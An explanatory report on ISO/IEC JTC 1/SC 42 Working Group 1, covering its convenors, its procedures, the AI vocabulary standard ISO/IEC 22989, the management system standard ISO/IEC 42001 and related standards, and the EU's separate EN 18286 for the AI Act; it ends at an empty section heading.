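# The convenors of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Working Group 1, which writes the foundational AI standards

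## What Working Group 1 does and what its convenor decides

Working Group 1 (WG 1) writes the foundational international standards on artificial intelligence (AI). It is a group of experts within SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together. The leader of a working group is called its convenor. Paul Cotton of Canada convened WG 1 from its start in 2018 through 2024, and SC 42 appointed Marta Janczarski of Ireland to follow him for 2025 to 2027.

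The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists Janczarski as convenor, although the parent committee's web page headed November 2024 still lists Cotton (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The committees' public pages from 2026 show no further change, but they are weak evidence. ISO's SC 42 page names no convenors. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Plenary, 4 – 8 May 2026* lists no appointment for WG 1, but SC 42 chooses its own convenors, so the parent committee would have had little reason to announce one.

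The WG 1 standards most relevant to this report are ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. WG 1's work is "foundational" in the sense that other groups reuse it. For example, SC 42's 2025 document on explaining the outputs of AI systems takes its account of the AI life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989.

### From ISO and IEC down to the working group

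Countries take part in ISO and IEC through national bodies, such as the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) or the Standards Council of Canada (SCC). The two organisations share one committee for information technology, JTC 1, in which each country has one vote. Laura Lindsay of the United States takes over as its chair in 2027, according to ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

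JTC 1 decided in 2017 to create SC 42. The new subcommittee held its first plenary, the meeting at which national bodies adopt resolutions, in Beijing in April 2018. There it set up one working group, WG 1, and three study groups. It now has four more working groups, which deal with data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. It also shares six joint groups with committees in fields such as health, finance and functional safety.

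SC 42 has grown large for a technical committee. According to its business plan, which went out for comment in September 2025, it had 49 voting and 26 observing national bodies, about 15 percent more than a year before, and over 800 individual experts. Around 250 people attend a plenary, half of them remotely. The subcommittee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. The only later figure on ISO's page is the 59 SC 42 standards that ISO links to the United Nations development goals, which may not be the same kind of count as the 40 published documents.

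In the subcommittee, voting members, which the rules call P-members, must vote and contribute to meetings, while observers receive the documents and may comment. This division does not apply to WG 1. National bodies appoint experts to the group, but the experts act in a personal capacity, so they may argue for a position that their own country later votes against.

### The convenor among the other officers

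Four kinds of officer have a hand in a WG 1 standard, and outsiders easily confuse them.

Wael William Diab of the United States chairs SC 42. He runs the plenaries, is responsible for managing the whole subcommittee and decides when a draft is ready for a vote by the national bodies. He has no vote himself. Diab has been chair since SC 42 was founded, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. He would need an exemption to continue after that, because the rules limit a chair to nine years in one committee.

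Heather Benko is the committee manager. She works for the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US national body, which provides SC 42's secretariat. The secretariat circulates drafts, compiles the comments on them, tracks deadlines and advises on procedure.

A project editor looks after the text of one standard. SC 42 appoints the editors itself, and it reappointed Wei Wei of Germany as editor of ISO/IEC 22989 in 2019 and 2020. An editor must follow the working group's instructions. The current rules also provide for a project leader, who manages the whole project and also serves as editor if the committee doesn't appoint one.

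The convenor stands between these people. Project leaders report to the convenor, and the convenor reports to SC 42.

### How SC 42 appoints a convenor

The rules come from the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. ISO/IEC (2026) issued a new edition this year, and Rossi (2026), ISO's director of standardization, gave its effective date as 5 October 2026 in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Until then, JTC 1 and its subcommittees had their own procedures, most recently in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024). Cotton and Janczarski both became convenor under older rules. The decision on who leads WG 1 after 2027 will be the first made under the new ones, unless the post becomes vacant early.

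SC 42 appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. The convenor's national body must confirm the appointment. Cotton's tenure fits this pattern. The group began in April 2018, SC 42 reconfirmed its convenors for another term in October 2021, and he left at the end of 2024.

Before a convenor's term ends, the committee manager must call for candidates and leave the call open for at least six weeks. The call is now required even when the sitting convenor wants to stay, which Rossi presents as a clarification. If only one candidate comes forward, the committee doesn't need a ballot. If there are several, the national bodies vote for six weeks and the candidate with the most votes wins. If the post becomes vacant unexpectedly, the committee's leadership can appoint an acting convenor for up to six months.

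The committee, not the convenor's country, is responsible for changing the convenor. Ireland had to confirm Janczarski but could not replace her with another Irish expert on its own.

The ISO/IEC Directives require a convenor to act in a "purely international capacity" and to set aside any national position. Chairs, project leaders and editors have the same duty. A chair therefore may not also serve as a national delegate in the same committee, but the clause on convenors does not explicitly prohibit this. That clause covers only nationality, so a convenor may keep a job with a company that has a stake in the outcome. The selection criteria favour candidates who already have a role and a good reputation in the sector. ISO and IEC have separate codes of conduct for everyone who takes part.

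### One standard from proposal to publication

The dates below are those of ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, which went from proposal to publication between 2018 and 2022. The majorities and deadlines come from the current Directives, but the standard was developed under earlier editions.

A standard begins as a new work item proposal, which national bodies, the secretariat, other committees and some partner organisations can submit. A convenor cannot submit one and needs one of these bodies to do it. The voting members of SC 42 then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve the proposal, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of those in favour must also commit experts to the work. Abstentions and votes against without a stated reason are not counted, in this vote or any later one. Members also decide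 in this ballot which working group gets the project.

The convenor has the most influence at the next stage, the working draft. By its second plenary, in October 2018, SC 42 could report that WG 1 had dealt with the comments on the vocabulary proposal and had a first working draft, with a second due on 8 November. The experts decide on such drafts by consensus rather than by vote. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and it does not require unanimity. The project leader normally leads the discussion of the text. The convenor arranges the meetings and their agendas, must treat every position equally, and reports the group's recommendations to SC 42. The Directives do not specify who declares consensus on a working draft. The convenor probably does this in most cases, since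 the convenor runs the group and reports for it, but a group that disagreed could say so on the record.

The group cannot redefine its own task during a project. Expanding a document's scope requires the approval of two-thirds of SC 42's voting members. In April 2019, WG 1 sought SC 42's approval even to clarify the wording of ISO/IEC 22989's scope, and SC 42 granted it.

Once the experts agree, the text becomes a committee draft and goes to all of SC 42's national bodies for eight to 16 weeks. They send comments but do not vote. The comments normally return to the working group, and the committee must respond to every one. Further drafts can follow. The chair decides when the national bodies have reached consensus, in consultation with the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. The convenor is not among those consulted unless he or she is also the project leader. If consensus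 is in doubt, approval by two-thirds of the members voting may be enough. Opponents have a right to be heard, and the leadership must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but an objection is not a veto.

The enquiry draft is the first text on which countries vote. The ballot lasts 12 weeks and is open to every national body, whether or not it belongs to SC 42. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from SC 42's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second test is often harder to meet. If all 49 voting members voted and nobody else did, the two-thirds rule would allow 16 votes against but the one-quarter rule would allow only 12, so 13 countries could block a draft that 36 support.

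After the vote, the working group reviews the comments again, and the chair chooses the next step after consulting the committee manager, the central office and either the project leader or the convenor. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise it usually returns as a final draft, whose technical content nobody may change, for a six-week vote with the same two tests. The central office then corrects remaining errors and publishes the standard within six weeks.

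A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, although an international standard can receive one extension of up to a year. A convenor who lets an argument over a definition run on therefore risks losing the project.

### What a convenor cannot do alone

Under the sequence above, a convenor cannot open a project, widen its scope, appoint its leader or editor, or send a text to a vote. Membership of the group depends on national bodies and partner organisations. A convenor may invite a guest to two meetings, after which the guest needs a proper appointment. If experts stop taking part, the convenor reports them and the central office removes them. After consulting the experts, a convenor may propose skipping the committee draft to save time, but the chair decides.

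National bodies can also appeal. They have eight weeks to appeal a decision of SC 42 to JTC 1, and can then go to ISO and IEC's management boards and finally to their governing councils. An appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or show a danger to the reputation of ISO or IEC, and work on the text continues in the meantime. Individual experts cannot appeal, so an expert who loses an argument in WG 1 has to persuade their national body to comment, vote against the draft or appeal.

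### What the public can see

Very little of this is public. ISO requires a user account for access to SC 42's working documents, so the public cannot read the drafts or the comments on them. The ISO/IEC Directives bar journalists from all meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said there. Only the meeting's leadership may speak publicly about the consensus reached, and only as part of an official press event. Meetings may be recorded if nobody objects, but the recording stays confidential, and its keeper must destroy it once the group has approved the minutes.

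The public record of WG 1 therefore consists of resolutions, business plans, plenary summaries, talks by participants and the published standards. These sources provide dates and outcomes but rarely explain the reasons for decisions. For instance, ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports in its summary of the April 2019 plenary that WG 1 replaced five definitions of "artificial intelligence" with a new one. The summary doesn't include the five definitions or name the people who argued for them, and it doesn't indicate whether Cotton, an editor or a group of national experts brought about the agreement.

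## Paul Cotton and the first AI vocabulary, 2018 to 2022

WG 1 was SC 42's only working group for six months after the Beijing plenary of April 2018. The study groups that started alongside it did not write standards. Three more working groups followed in October, at the plenary in Sunnyvale, California, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Diab, the SC 42 chair, recalled in ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022) that the subcommittee started with two projects and just under a dozen national bodies. He did not name the projects, but they were almost certainly the two in WG 1, the vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989) and a framework for describing AI systems that use machine learning (ISO/IEC 23053). SC 42 also inherited some big data standards from another group, but its new work on AI began with WG 1.

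### Cotton and the two editors

Paul Cotton was a standards specialist, not an AI researcher. According to his biography in SC 42's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June*, he had worked in software development and IT standards for more than 50 years and had two degrees in computer science from the University of Waterloo. He led Microsoft's standards work on XML query, web services, HTML5 and cloud computing, in bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium. He also represented Canada in the JTC 1 subcommittees for database languages and cloud computing.

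Cotton retired from Microsoft in 2017, the year before WG 1 began. While convenor, he was founder and president of a firm, PBC & Associates. The biography doesn't describe the firm's business or clients, so it is unclear who, if anyone, paid for his work in WG 1.

Wei Wei of Germany edited the vocabulary. He was a technical relations executive at IBM Europe, had earlier worked for Nokia and Vodafone, and was a vice-chair of the AI committee at DIN, the German national body. Milan Patel of the United Kingdom edited ISO/IEC 23053. He was a national standards officer at Microsoft and chaired the AI committee of the British Standards Institution (BSI). These details come from SC 42's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 24 and 25 May* (2022).

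Both editors worked for large technology companies and held senior posts in the national committees that follow SC 42. The rules allow this, and the plenary summaries don't show whether these ties affected the text.

SC 42 reappointed Patel and Wei in 2019 and 2020 and reconfirmed Cotton in October 2021. By then, WG 1 was also writing the management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and the vocabulary was still nine months from publication.

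### From five definitions to one

At the Dublin plenary in April 2019, WG 1 replaced the five definitions of "artificial intelligence" in its draft with a single one. Neither the plenary summary nor a later talk by Cotton, Patel and Wei includes the five definitions, and the summary also omits the wording of the new one.

*Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), may contain the definition WG 1 agreed. It defines AI as the "capability of an engineered system to acquire, process, and apply knowledge and skills" and credits this wording to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, but that edition defines the term differently. The wording more likely comes from ISO/IEC TR 24028, the overview of AI trustworthiness that SC 42 published in May 2020. The Dublin plenary sent that report to a ballot, so its definition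 could be the one WG 1 had just agreed. The public summaries don't confirm this or rule it out.

A definition based on capability is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what it means for a machine to have knowledge or a skill. It is also debatable whether expert systems, a classic form of AI that applies rules supplied by human specialists, "acquire" anything. The published vocabulary avoids both difficulties because it defines an AI system by what the system produces. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) also states in its introduction that words such as "learning" and "understanding" are not intended to anthropomorphise AI systems. A note to the term "knowledge" explains that a system can hold knowledge without understanding it.

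Cotton, Patel and Wei described the work publicly in late May 2022, and their slides are in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO/IEC AI Workshop Series*. They called defining "AI system" the "most challenging task" in the vocabulary and said WG 1's experts had spent the most time on it. Consensus was difficult because people from different backgrounds had different views. Experts and national bodies submitted many definitions, including some from ISO's terminology database, an EU expert group, the draft EU AI Act, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a source given only as "Oxford", probably the dictionary.

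The draft AI Act dates from April 2021, so WG 1 was still comparing definitions at least two years after the Dublin agreement. Its eventual solution was to describe what an AI system does in the main text and how it works in a note. The slides credit WG 1's experts as a group and don't identify who proposed this.

### The 2022 definition, phrase by phrase

In the published standard, an AI system is an "engineered system" that produces outputs for a set of "human-defined objectives". The definition gives four examples of outputs, introduced by "such as": decisions, recommendations, forecasts and content.

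The words "engineered system" exclude human and animal intelligence but allow hardware as well as software, so a whole robot, including its motors and sensors, can qualify.

The words "such as" leave the list of outputs open. WG 1 had included "content", which covers programs that write text or make pictures, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It probably chose "forecasts" over the more usual "predictions" to avoid a circular definition. The standard defines "prediction" as the primary output of any AI system, even a translation or a synthetic image, so using the word to define an AI system would have made each term depend on the other.

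The definition doesn't require the outputs to have any effect, so a program whose recommendations nobody reads is still an AI system. The OECD and draft EU definitions, which the speakers compared with their own, instead refer to outputs that influence an environment.

All three definitions use the phrase "human-defined objectives", which means that people give the system its purpose but don't have to specify the steps or foresee the results. The phrase is less clear about a system that changes its own goals. On a strict reading, the system stops being an AI system once it pursues an objective that no human set, while a looser reading requires only that people set the original objectives. The looser reading seems more sensible, since it would be strange for a system to leave the scope of AI standards by becoming harder to control, but the text doesn't settle which reading is right.

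The definition is also very broad, since it does not require a system to learn, to contain a model or to use any particular technique. According to the note on how AI systems work, a system "can use" techniques related to AI to develop a model, but it does not have to. A spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales with a fixed formula meets the main text of the definition as well as a neural network does, because someone engineered it, it generates a forecast, and it serves a human objective.

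The note does little to exclude the spreadsheet, because a reader would first need to know which techniques are related to AI. But the standard defines AI as the research and development of AI systems, and "AI system" is the term in dispute.

This breadth can be defended. A list of techniques, such as the one annexed to the EU draft, can become outdated, and requiring that a system learn would exclude many expert systems. A vocabulary can also define AI broadly because each standard that uses the vocabulary sets its own scope. A law that copied the wording would have to limit its scope elsewhere, or it would regulate a great deal of ordinary software.

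The 2022 text defines "artificial intelligence" as a field, or in the words of its introduction, "in the sense of a discipline only". The earlier capability definition had treated AI as something a machine could have. In the 2022 terminology, people research and develop AI, but companies buy and auditors examine AI systems. The everyday practice of calling a chatbot "an AI" doesn't fit this terminology.

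### Autonomous systems and general AI

The standard defines "autonomous" much more narrowly than most people do. A system is automated if, under specified conditions, it works without human intervention. It is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The opposite of autonomy is "heteronomy", the condition of a system that operates under such constraints.

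A driverless taxi that chooses its own route is therefore automated. It would be autonomous if it could decide, without anyone's permission, to deliver parcels instead of carrying passengers. So the standard's chapter on applications refers to "automated vehicles", and a second note to the definition of an AI system mentions varying levels of automation, not autonomy.

This usage prevents a company from calling a product autonomous merely because nobody is operating it. It can also cause misunderstanding, because engineers, journalists and lawmakers often call such products autonomous. A reader who compares ISO/IEC 22989 with another document has to check which sense the other document uses.

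The boundary between narrow and general AI is less precise. Narrow AI focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem. General AI, which the standard also calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, handles a broad range of tasks with "a satisfactory level of performance". The standard does not specify how many tasks are enough or who judges the performance. A current chatbot that translates, writes programs and answers medical questions could well qualify as general AI.

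According to a note, people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can. The main entry does not require this, so two people could both rely on the standard and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

### Machine learning and ISO/IEC 23053

An AI system, as the vocabulary defines it, can be built with or without machine learning. The standard distinguishes symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, from subsymbolic AI, which encodes information implicitly and can derive it from experience or raw data. Typical examples are expert systems for symbolic AI and neural networks for subsymbolic AI.

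In the functional diagram that Cotton, Patel and Wei presented, a model processes inputs and produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or actions. Machine learning uses training data to build or update that model. Human design, engineering and oversight surround the whole process. The standard defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, such as a process or a set of data, so people can write a model by hand. The standard uses "continuous learning" to mean training that continues while a system is in use.

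Some of the definitions have practical consequences. Test data, which developers use to assess the final model, must be separate from both the training data and the validation data. A developer who measures a model's accuracy on examples used to train it has not used test data in the standard's sense.

ISO/IEC 23053, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)*, arranges such concepts into a working process. It came out on 20 June 2022, a month before the vocabulary it builds on, and describes a generic system that uses machine learning in 36 pages. In the talk, the speakers reduced its framework to four elements: data, software tools and techniques, the model, and the task the model performs to solve a problem.

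A spam filter shows how the process works for supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the correct answers. The developers first define the problem as separating spam from other email. They collect messages, prepare them and label each one, then divide them into training, validation and test data. Next they choose an algorithm, train candidate models with it and select the best one. They evaluate that model with an agreed measure, such as the share of spam it catches.

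The filter is then used on new messages, called production data in the vocabulary. For each message, the model makes a prediction, for instance that it is probably spam, and the system makes a decision, such as moving it to another folder. The developers validate the complete system as well as the model, because a good model can be part of a badly designed filter. If performance falls as spammers change their methods, the developers can retrain the model and repeat the process.

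The vocabulary covers an AI system's life from the first idea to retirement. At the Dublin plenary, WG 1 reported that it intended to make the draft's generic IT life cycle more specific to AI. In the version presented in 2022, developers who use continuous learning must keep validating the system during operation, since its behaviour may change after release. Re-evaluation can lead them to revise the original objectives, and retirement includes disposing of the data and the model.

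ISO/IEC 22989 also defines roles for people and organisations involved with AI systems. These include AI providers, producers, customers and partners, with auditors and suppliers of data counted as partners. "AI subjects" include the people whose data a system uses. If a hospital bought a diagnostic system, for example, it would be an AI customer, and a patient whose scans the system analyses would be an AI subject. These distinctions matter for a management standard, which has to assign duties to an organisation according to its role.

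### Publication and free access

Diab told ANSI in an interview that thirty-five countries voted on the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 22989. Interest had spread well beyond the dozen or so countries present at the start. He said academics, regulators, ethicists and legal experts had taken part alongside technologists, but he gave no breakdown of the participants, and the vote count doesn't show how much influence each group had.

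ISO and IEC published the vocabulary on 19 July 2022. At its plenary in Berlin in April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make the standard freely available. The public summary does not give a reason, but free access would make the vocabulary more useful because people could check a definition without paying.

The request succeeded within five months. Chatterjee (2023), in *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*, reported on 15 September 2023 that the two organisations had released the document, which defines more than 110 concepts, to the public. They did not release ISO/IEC 23053 with it. ISO/IEC's preview of that standard directs readers to ANSI's store to buy the full text.

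## The AI management system standard and its companions, 2019 to 2025

While WG 1 was still writing the vocabulary, SC 42 started work on ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard. Such a standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies and processes, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets them. ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security are well-known examples.

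### From advisory group to publication

SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard at its Tokyo plenary in October 2019. In April 2020 it approved a justification study, which ISO requires before a committee starts a new standard of this type. It approved the project in October 2020 and gave it to WG 1. These dates come from the plenary summaries of ISO/IEC JTC 1. Standards New Zealand's *Manage risk and maximise opportunity* dates the project to 2017, but that is when ISO and IEC created SC 42.

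National bodies voted on the final draft from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The vote opened just under three years after SC 42 approved the project, which would barely meet the time limit in today's rules. Digital Watch's *ISO/IEC 42001* reported that ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

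ISO's management system standards share a "harmonized structure", with identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions, and much of the same wording. WG 1's own work is therefore mostly in the parts specific to AI, such as the impact assessment and the annexes.

### The project editor and the American claim

The project editor was Marta Janczarski, who later became convenor of WG 1. Her biography for a June 2023 SC 42 workshop lists her as project editor and as Microsoft Ireland's national standards officer. She also chaired the Irish committee that follows international work on information security and privacy. The public record doesn't show when she became editor, and it doesn't name a co-editor.

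ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) carried the subtitle "U.S. Leads Efforts to Develop ISO/IEC 42001". The article cites ANSI's role as the secretariat of JTC 1, two levels above WG 1, as evidence. Americans also chaired and managed SC 42, though the article doesn't mention this. But it names no American editor, and Ireland's NSAI reported, while the standard was in its final draft, that a member of its own AI committee was the project editor.

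The law firm DLA Piper (2024) repeated this and added that project editors also contribute to the text. So the United States led the committees that oversaw the project, a Canadian convened the group that wrote the standard, and an expert from Ireland edited it.

### How the standard works

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Its requirements apply to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. To conform, an organisation must meet Clauses 4 to 10.

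The organisation first identifies the relevant laws, contracts and other circumstances, the people its AI affects, and its own role. The standard refers to ISO/IEC 22989 for a list of roles. The organisation then decides which of its activities the management system will cover and writes this scope down. Top management must adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities.

Planning involves a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment identifies what could help the organisation reach its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so. The organisation must consider the consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, how likely each risk realistically is. It then compares the results with risk criteria it has set. The impact assessment covers what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups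 and societies, but leaves out the organisation's own interests. The organisation must consider the impact assessment's results in its risk assessment.

Next, the organisation chooses how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a test, a rule or a technical device. The organisation compares its choices with the 38 controls in Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked a necessary one.

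| Area in Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Create a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computers and people behind a system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on individuals and society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
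| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report adverse impacts |
| Use of AI | 3 | Use a system only for its intended purposes |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with suppliers and customers |

Annex A is formally part of the requirements, but an organisation may leave out some of the annex's controls and add its own. The statement of applicability records each inclusion and exclusion, with the reason for it. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

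Annex B adds guidance on each control. For example, it recommends that the process for reporting concerns include confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. An organisation can implement a control differently without having to justify departing from the guidance.

The remaining clauses require the organisation to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are coming. It must also monitor performance, carry out internal audits and report the results to top management, which reviews the whole system. When something fails to meet a requirement, the organisation has to correct it, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

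### A worked example: hiring software

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. In the vocabulary's terms, the firm is an AI provider and producer, the employers who buy the software are AI customers, and the applicants are AI subjects. The firm limits its management system to the unit that develops and supports this product.

In its impact assessment, the firm finds that the software could unfairly exclude people from work. It also identifies a foreseeable misuse, in which an employer rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. In the risk assessment, the firm notes that the training data consists of past hiring decisions, which may have favoured men.

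The firm requires women's selection rate to be at least 90 percent of men's when the two groups have comparable qualifications. In a test, the software recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 225 of 1,000 women. The women's rate of 22.5 percent is only 75 percent of the men's rate of 30 percent, so the risk is unacceptable under the firm's criterion.

The firm treats the risk by checking the origin and quality of the data, retraining the model and setting a validation test that each new version must pass. It tells employers not to reject applicants automatically, logs the software's recommendations and gives applicants a way to report harm. These measures all correspond to controls in Annex A. The firm also adds its own control, a yearly bias test by an outside laboratory. It excludes the controls on using AI because the unit doesn't use any itself, and it records that reason in the statement of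 applicability. After retraining, the software recommends 280 men and 260 women, a ratio of about 93 percent, and management accepts the remaining risk.

The firm then runs the system long enough to produce records, audits itself and holds a management review. NSAI, which offers certification, advises organisations to begin with a self-assessment or gap analysis and close the gaps before applying.

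The certification body audits the firm in two stages. It first examines the firm's documents and readiness, then looks for evidence that staff follow the documented processes. An auditor might pick one release of the software and ask for its test results, the approval to deploy it and the complaints that followed. If the firm had released a version that failed the firm's own test, the auditor would record a nonconformity and the firm would have to deal with it. If the management system meets the requirements, the firm gets a certificate for the scope it chose.

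### The companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but leaves the method largely to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on how to do one. SC 42 launched the ballot on the proposal in April 2022. Peter Deussen of Germany, who had also edited the committee's standard on AI risk management, edited the guidance. Like Janczarski at the time of ISO/IEC 42001, he was a national standards officer at Microsoft, so Microsoft employees edited both the management system standard and its guidance on impact assessment.

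ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Its editor, Susanne Kuch, worked for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, which assesses whether certification companies are competent and impartial enough to issue certificates. The standard appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the first companies to certify AI management systems had only the general rules for auditing management systems and drafts of the AI-specific ones.

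WG 1 also wanted guidelines for the audits. On its recommendation, SC 42 registered a preliminary project in April 2024 under Yonosuke Harada of Japan, according to SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). A preliminary project lets experts explore a subject before the national bodies vote on whether to write a standard. The project, by then numbered 42114, was still preliminary when its editors were reappointed that October, according to SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

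At the April 2024 meeting, SC 42 also approved a proposal for a handbook on ISO/IEC 42001 for small and medium-sized firms and sent it to an ISO advisory group for consideration. Small firms may well need one, since they have to run the same cycle of assessments, audits and reviews as large companies. ISO/IEC 42003, a fuller guide for organisations of any size, was registered as a project on 11 March 2025. The scope published by ISO/IEC includes the skills that professionals in AI management systems need. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists this implementation guidance as an extension of the committee's existing work.

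### Adoption and the dispute over certificates

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, and NSAI published the Irish edition, *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), on 2 April. European adoption makes the standard easier to use across Europe, but it doesn't show how many companies follow it.

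The main criticism of certification is that it covers an organisation's processes and not the safety of its AI models. This description is accurate, and supporters of the standard accept it. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, confirms that auditors assess the management system. The scope can be a single department. A new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable procedures, policies and governance structures.

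The standard sets no maximum for bias, error or any other harm. In the hiring example, a competitor that required a ratio of only 70 percent could have accepted the first version of the software, whose ratio was 75 percent, and still obtained a certificate. The competitor would have to take account of discrimination law, because its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But where the law gives no figure, two certified firms can apply very different limits, and a customer who sees only their certificates cannot tell which firm is stricter.

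Diab, the chair of SC 42, defended the standard in ANSI's article, saying that it adapts a "proven management systems approach" to AI and that certification would increase consumer confidence in AI systems. The text of the standard suggests another reason for this approach. When a system learns continuously, a test of one version can soon be out of date, but a management system requires the company to keep monitoring, reassess after significant changes and correct failures.

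This is a good reason to require such a system, but it doesn't turn the certificate into evidence that a particular model is safe. A company can follow its procedures carefully and still miss a dangerous behaviour because nobody knows how to test for it. The case for greater consumer confidence would be stronger if certified companies had fewer serious incidents than similar uncertified companies. Neither Diab nor the AIQI Consortium offers such a comparison.

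People promoting the standards have sometimes blurred the distinction between certifying AI systems and certifying management systems. At the June 2023 workshop, Cotton, Janczarski, Kuch and Kim Lucy of Microsoft gave a talk on standards for "responsible and certifiable AI systems", although ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 provide for certifying management systems. In October 2024, SC 42 approved a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to write a separate framework, later numbered ISO/IEC 42007, for schemes that assess the AI systems themselves.

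The certificate is most useful to a buyer as a starting point, because it shows that the supplier should have a risk assessment, test records and a statement of applicability. The buyer can ask for the certificate's scope and the results that apply to the product, but the standard lets the supplier decide how much to disclose.

### Why Europe wrote its own standard

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. NSAI expected ISO/IEC 42001 to help with this. When the standard was in final draft, NSAI described AI management and risk management standards as the highest priority for the Act and said ISO/IEC 42001 was intended as the basis for assessing conformity.

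That plan failed. In May 2024 the AI Office, the European Commission's centre for AI policy, said the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Leon Smith, who leads SC 42's joint group on testing. The European committee for AI standards, JTC 21, wrote a separate standard for Article 17.

The two texts have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its objectives, its criteria for acceptable risk and most of its controls. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. The Act is product legislation concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires the provider's quality system to include specific elements, such as a strategy for complying with the Act, monitoring of products on the market and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.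 ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to plan how it will tell users about incidents and to work out what else it must report, but it doesn't contain the Act's reporting procedure.

Companies that follow a European standard also need the EU to have cited it in its Official Journal as giving a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The letters "EN" in front of a standard's number are not enough, and NSAI warns buyers on its shop page for the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 to check for the citation.

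The draft for Article 17, prEN 18286, went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN's *prEN 18286* gave a publication date of 31 January 2027, but the European standards organisations adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 as EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first published standard in support of the Act. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) recommends it particularly to providers of high-risk systems. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

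Providers have more time to adopt it than the Act originally allowed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. A recital of this law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to delays in preparing the standards.

The hiring firm would be affected if it sold its software in the EU, since *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists hiring among the high-risk uses. The firm could keep its policy, audits and management reviews and add the procedures that EN 18286 requires. It could instead continue with ISO/IEC 42001 alone, because using a European standard is voluntary, but it would then have to show by other means that it complies with Article 17. Either way, the software itself would have to meet the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems,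 including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

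## The change of convenor and the revision of the vocabulary, 2023 to 2026

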